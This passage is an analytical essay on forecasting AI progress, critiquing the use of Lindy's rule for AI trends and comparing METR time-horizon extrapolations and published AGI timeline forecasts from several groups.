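Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under this formula. The average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. The formula is a Pareto distribution with a = 1, where the chance of a trend surviving to x times its present age is 1/x^a. If a = 2, the average remaining life is seven years, but the median is only 2.9 and the chance of the trend ending within two years rises to 40 percent. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what it would mean for AI to follow a Pareto distribution.

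### Testing the seven years

The choice of starting date matters even more. The table applies the formula to four dates from which one could count in May 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% | 75% |
| Start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 24% |
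| Kurzweil's computing chart, 1900 | 126 | 2% | 4% |

Someone who wants a high or low probability can usually find a start date that gives it. Alexander himself calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary.

His own wording arguably supports using a different row, because he writes that the expected time until a trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. If the faster progress that Epoch AI found among reasoning models was such a change, that time is measured from September 2024, and the median time remaining is 1.7 years. A forecaster who cares only whether progress stays at least as fast as it was in 2019 can ignore the change and keep the seven-year figure.

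A trend can also end because progress speeds up. In a sense, this has already happened to METR's original seven-month trend. Lindy's rule doesn't predict the direction of the next change, so the 22 percent covers both acceleration and slowdown.

Lindy's rule also applies only when the forecaster has no idea how long such trends usually last. It fails badly for human lifespans, since a woman of 90 will almost certainly not live to 180. AI investment is more like a lifespan than like the geyser. The rule would give its recent growth rate an even chance of lasting seven more years, which is effectively impossible, so the forecast has to use the spending model instead.

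The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People seldom ask how long a trend will last until it has become famous, and by then it may be well past its midpoint. The rule would then overestimate how long the trend will continue.

Even so, the rule has the advantage of erring equally often in each direction when used at random moments in a trend's life. For a trend of any length, the median forecast is too short during the first half and too long during the second. The energy and fertility forecasts that Alexander criticises, by contrast, kept erring in the same direction. But the rule gives no warning that a trend is about to end.

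Alexander uses Lindy's rule to argue that anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they reject the rule. That is fair, but the same demand applies to people who predict that AI will reach such a level. If the trend has lasted seven years, as Alexander says, the rule gives it only a 58 percent chance of lasting another five.

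### Are breakthroughs one trend?

Critics also object that AI progress is a series of separate inventions, each of which eventually stops producing gains, rather than a single process with an age. Past inventions might then be little help in predicting whether the next will arrive in time. Nail-making is an example of such a series ending. Cut nails replaced hand-forged ones, wire nails replaced cut ones, and the real price fell by about 90 percent between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. Then no better method came along and the price stopped falling.

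Treating the breakthroughs as separate doesn't get rid of Lindy's rule, though. Suppose that each time progress needs a new technique, researchers find one with the same unknown probability. Laplace's rule of succession then applies, as it did to Kurzweil's computing paradigms. After n successes in a row, the chance that the next k attempts also succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

Lindy's rule can also be applied to breakthroughs instead of years. Alexander lists two landmark advances since the transformer, the design behind today's language models: training on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. Under this rule, after two successes, the next attempt has a 3 in 4 chance of succeeding, and the next three have a 1 in 2 chance of all succeeding.

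The objection does show how little evidence there is, because seven years of steady progress include only two successful replacements, which are just two data points. The objection is even stronger if researchers find the easiest techniques first, because the probability of finding another then falls with each one.

Alexander answers the objection in a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models cannot become AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, and asks how long a replacement would take. The transformer appeared nine years before the post, so Lindy's rule gives a median wait of nine years for the next advance of that size, and 16 years for one as large as modern deep learning. The rule also gives a 25% chance that the advance arrives within a third of the median time, which is three years in the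 first case and about five in the second. Even a forecaster who agrees with Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus that language models are the wrong route shouldn't dismiss AGI by the early 2030s.

He also expects little delay between invention and use. He argues that the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and that a new method could use existing data centres. If language models stopped improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies tried ideas they already had.

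The wait of a few months is the weakest part of his argument. His own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, and modern deep learning in 2010. The field has far more researchers and computers now, so another gap that long seems unlikely, but nothing in the list supports a wait of months. He answers the worry that easy ideas run out by noting that the number of researchers also grows, which has kept the time between advances roughly constant. But this works only while the research effort keeps growing, as Bloom and colleagues found for transistors.

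### From two days to a working month

In spring 2026, METR put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days. A forecast for when the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours shows how much depends on the curve. The number of doublings required is

log2(167 / 16) = 3.4

This takes about 10 months at METR's fastest estimate of 89 days per doubling, 14 months at four months per doubling, and 24 months at seven months per doubling.

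Each pace has some support. The 89-day doubling time comes from the models METR measured after 2023. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used 4 to 4.5 months. A return to seven months is plausible if part of the recent speed came from a one-time change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January results, argues that developers have been rapidly raising the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, because that share cannot keep growing so fast once it is large.

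Two more curves cover the possibilities people argue about most. In the first, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity after 40 months. The second is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours. The weights in the table are illustrative, and readers with different views can change them.

| Curve | Weight | Time to reach 167 hours | Horizon after 1 year | Horizon after 5 years |
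|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 20% | 10 months | 275 hours | 24 million hours |
| Accelerating, first doubling 4 months | 10% | 12 months | 167 hours | none |
| Doubling every 4 months | 35% | 14 months | 128 hours | 520,000 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 20% | 24 months | 53 hours | 6,100 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 15% | never | 60 hours | 100 hours |

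Adding the weights in order of arrival gives a 20 percent chance of a one-month horizon within 10 months, 65 percent within 14 months and 85 percent within two years. Measured from April 2026, the median arrival date is around June 2027. Doubling the weight on the S-curve, and shrinking the others in proportion, lowers the chance of a one-month horizon by June 2027 from 65 to about 54 percent but doesn't move the median.

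After one year, the highest value in the table is about five times the lowest. That spread is smaller than the uncertainty in a single good measurement: METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13. After five years, the three steady exponentials differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, and the S-curve is lower than all three. The largest figure, 24 million hours, is 12,000 years of work for one person. No human has ever done a task that long, so the measure would stop being meaningful long before then.

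The weights should also change with the length of the forecast. Under Lindy's rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 14 percent chance of ending within 14 months, close to the 15 percent weight on the S-curve, and a 42 percent chance of ending within five years. Some of that 42 percent covers trends that end by speeding up instead of leveling off, but a forecaster who keeps the S-curve at 15 percent for a five-year forecast is still relying on the trend more than the rule supports.

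Over the short term, the starting value matters more than the curve. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and converted Mythos Preview's gain in ECI points into 2.86 doublings, which gives a horizon of 87 hours instead of 16. A working month is less than one doubling from 87 hours, so even doubling every seven months would have reached it by November 2026. The estimate depends on the relationship between ECI points and time horizons holding for horizons so long that METR could barely measure them.

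For real work, the forecast date may instead need to move later. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR measures. If the target is a month of such an expert's work, the required horizon could be ten times longer. Reaching it would take another 3.3 doublings, which would add about 10 months at the fastest steady pace and 23 at the slowest.

### Deciding in advance what would count

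After a surprising result, people can easily explain why it fits their favourite curve. Writing down each curve's predictions beforehand makes this harder and lets a forecaster calculate how much to change the weight they give each curve.

Suppose METR measures a horizon of 50 hours for the best model in April 2027, and that its measurements are typically off by a factor of two. Multiplying each weight by how probable that reading is on its curve, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100 percent, changes the weights as follows:

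| Curve | Weight before | Weight after a reading of 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 20% | 2% |
| Accelerating | 10% | 4% |
| Doubling every 4 months | 35% | 27% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 20% | 39% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 15% | 28% |

The reading nearly rules out the fastest curve. But it raises the probabilities of the S-curve and the seven-month exponential by almost the same proportion, because both predict similar values after a year. Further readings of the horizon would not distinguish between the two for some time.

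Evidence about inputs could distinguish between these curves sooner. If a new model used ten times the training compute and gained only three or four ECI points instead of the usual 15 or so, forecasters should put much more weight on the S-curve. If the usual gain continued but companies stopped raising their spending, slow exponential growth would be the better explanation. The key evidence for the accelerating curve would be faster progress at a company whose computing power and staff had stayed the same.

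Forecasters should test predictions about real work separately. If OpenAI's next update again implies almost no growth in the 80 percent horizon on its research tasks, they should give less weight to fast growth curves for reliable, unsupervised work, even if METR's 50 percent horizon is still doubling every few months.

### What forecasters assume about the shape

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Part of the gap comes from what they are forecasting.

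| Forecaster | Milestone | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: passes a Turing test and three set tests, including a video game | August 2028 |
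| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: passes a harder Turing test and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project is the most explicit about the growth curves it uses. Its original model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much more computing power and algorithmic progress an Automated Coder would need. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially as computing power and algorithmic progress increase. These disagreements can lead to vastly different forecast dates.

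They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would work twice as fast after one doubling, 3 times as fast after two and 5 times as fast after three. Extrapolating uplift avoids the question of what a task lasting a year would look like, but it depends heavily on what engineers report about their own productivity.

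The group's dates have moved quickly. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In the group's latest forecast, from November, every author considered that milestone likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, from which they concluded that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.) Under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

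The forecasters then compared several methods. Extrapolating "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions, in a straight line gave July or September 2027. An exponential curve fitted to staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gave late 2027. The runs of the forecasters' own model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up had a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May pushed the date later.

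Using several curves is good practice, but most of these depend on recent data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Selecting the runs that match a surprising result is also risky when the model may have the wrong structure, because the surviving runs can match for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. It deserves credit for publishing the probabilities that revealed the failure, but the model's February date should now count for less.

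Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute combine many people's judgements without requiring them to state a growth curve. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart largely because only the later one is for an AI with physical skill. The institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the panel's median date was 2050, which implies a chance of roughly 40 percent by that year. Under the same assumption, a separate group with strong forecasting records had a median of 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

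Different definitions don't explain the whole gap. An AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks would also meet the institute's definition, yet the AI Futures Project gives such an AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether skill in coding will carry over to other work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists and prominent sceptics of such forecasts, reject the idea of a single curve. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. They expect the economic effects to take decades and give no date for AGI, which they don't consider a useful milestone. When METR added open-ended tasks in November 2026, Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised that models fell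 short on them, according to Newsroom America.

Their position is hard to refute with capability data. Even very fast growth on METR's chart could be consistent with it, because they doubt that the chart measures what limits AI's effects. A forecaster who gives their position weight should therefore say what would count against it. One example would be large companies handing AI whole projects, including the decisions about what to do, within a year or two of models first managing such projects in tests.
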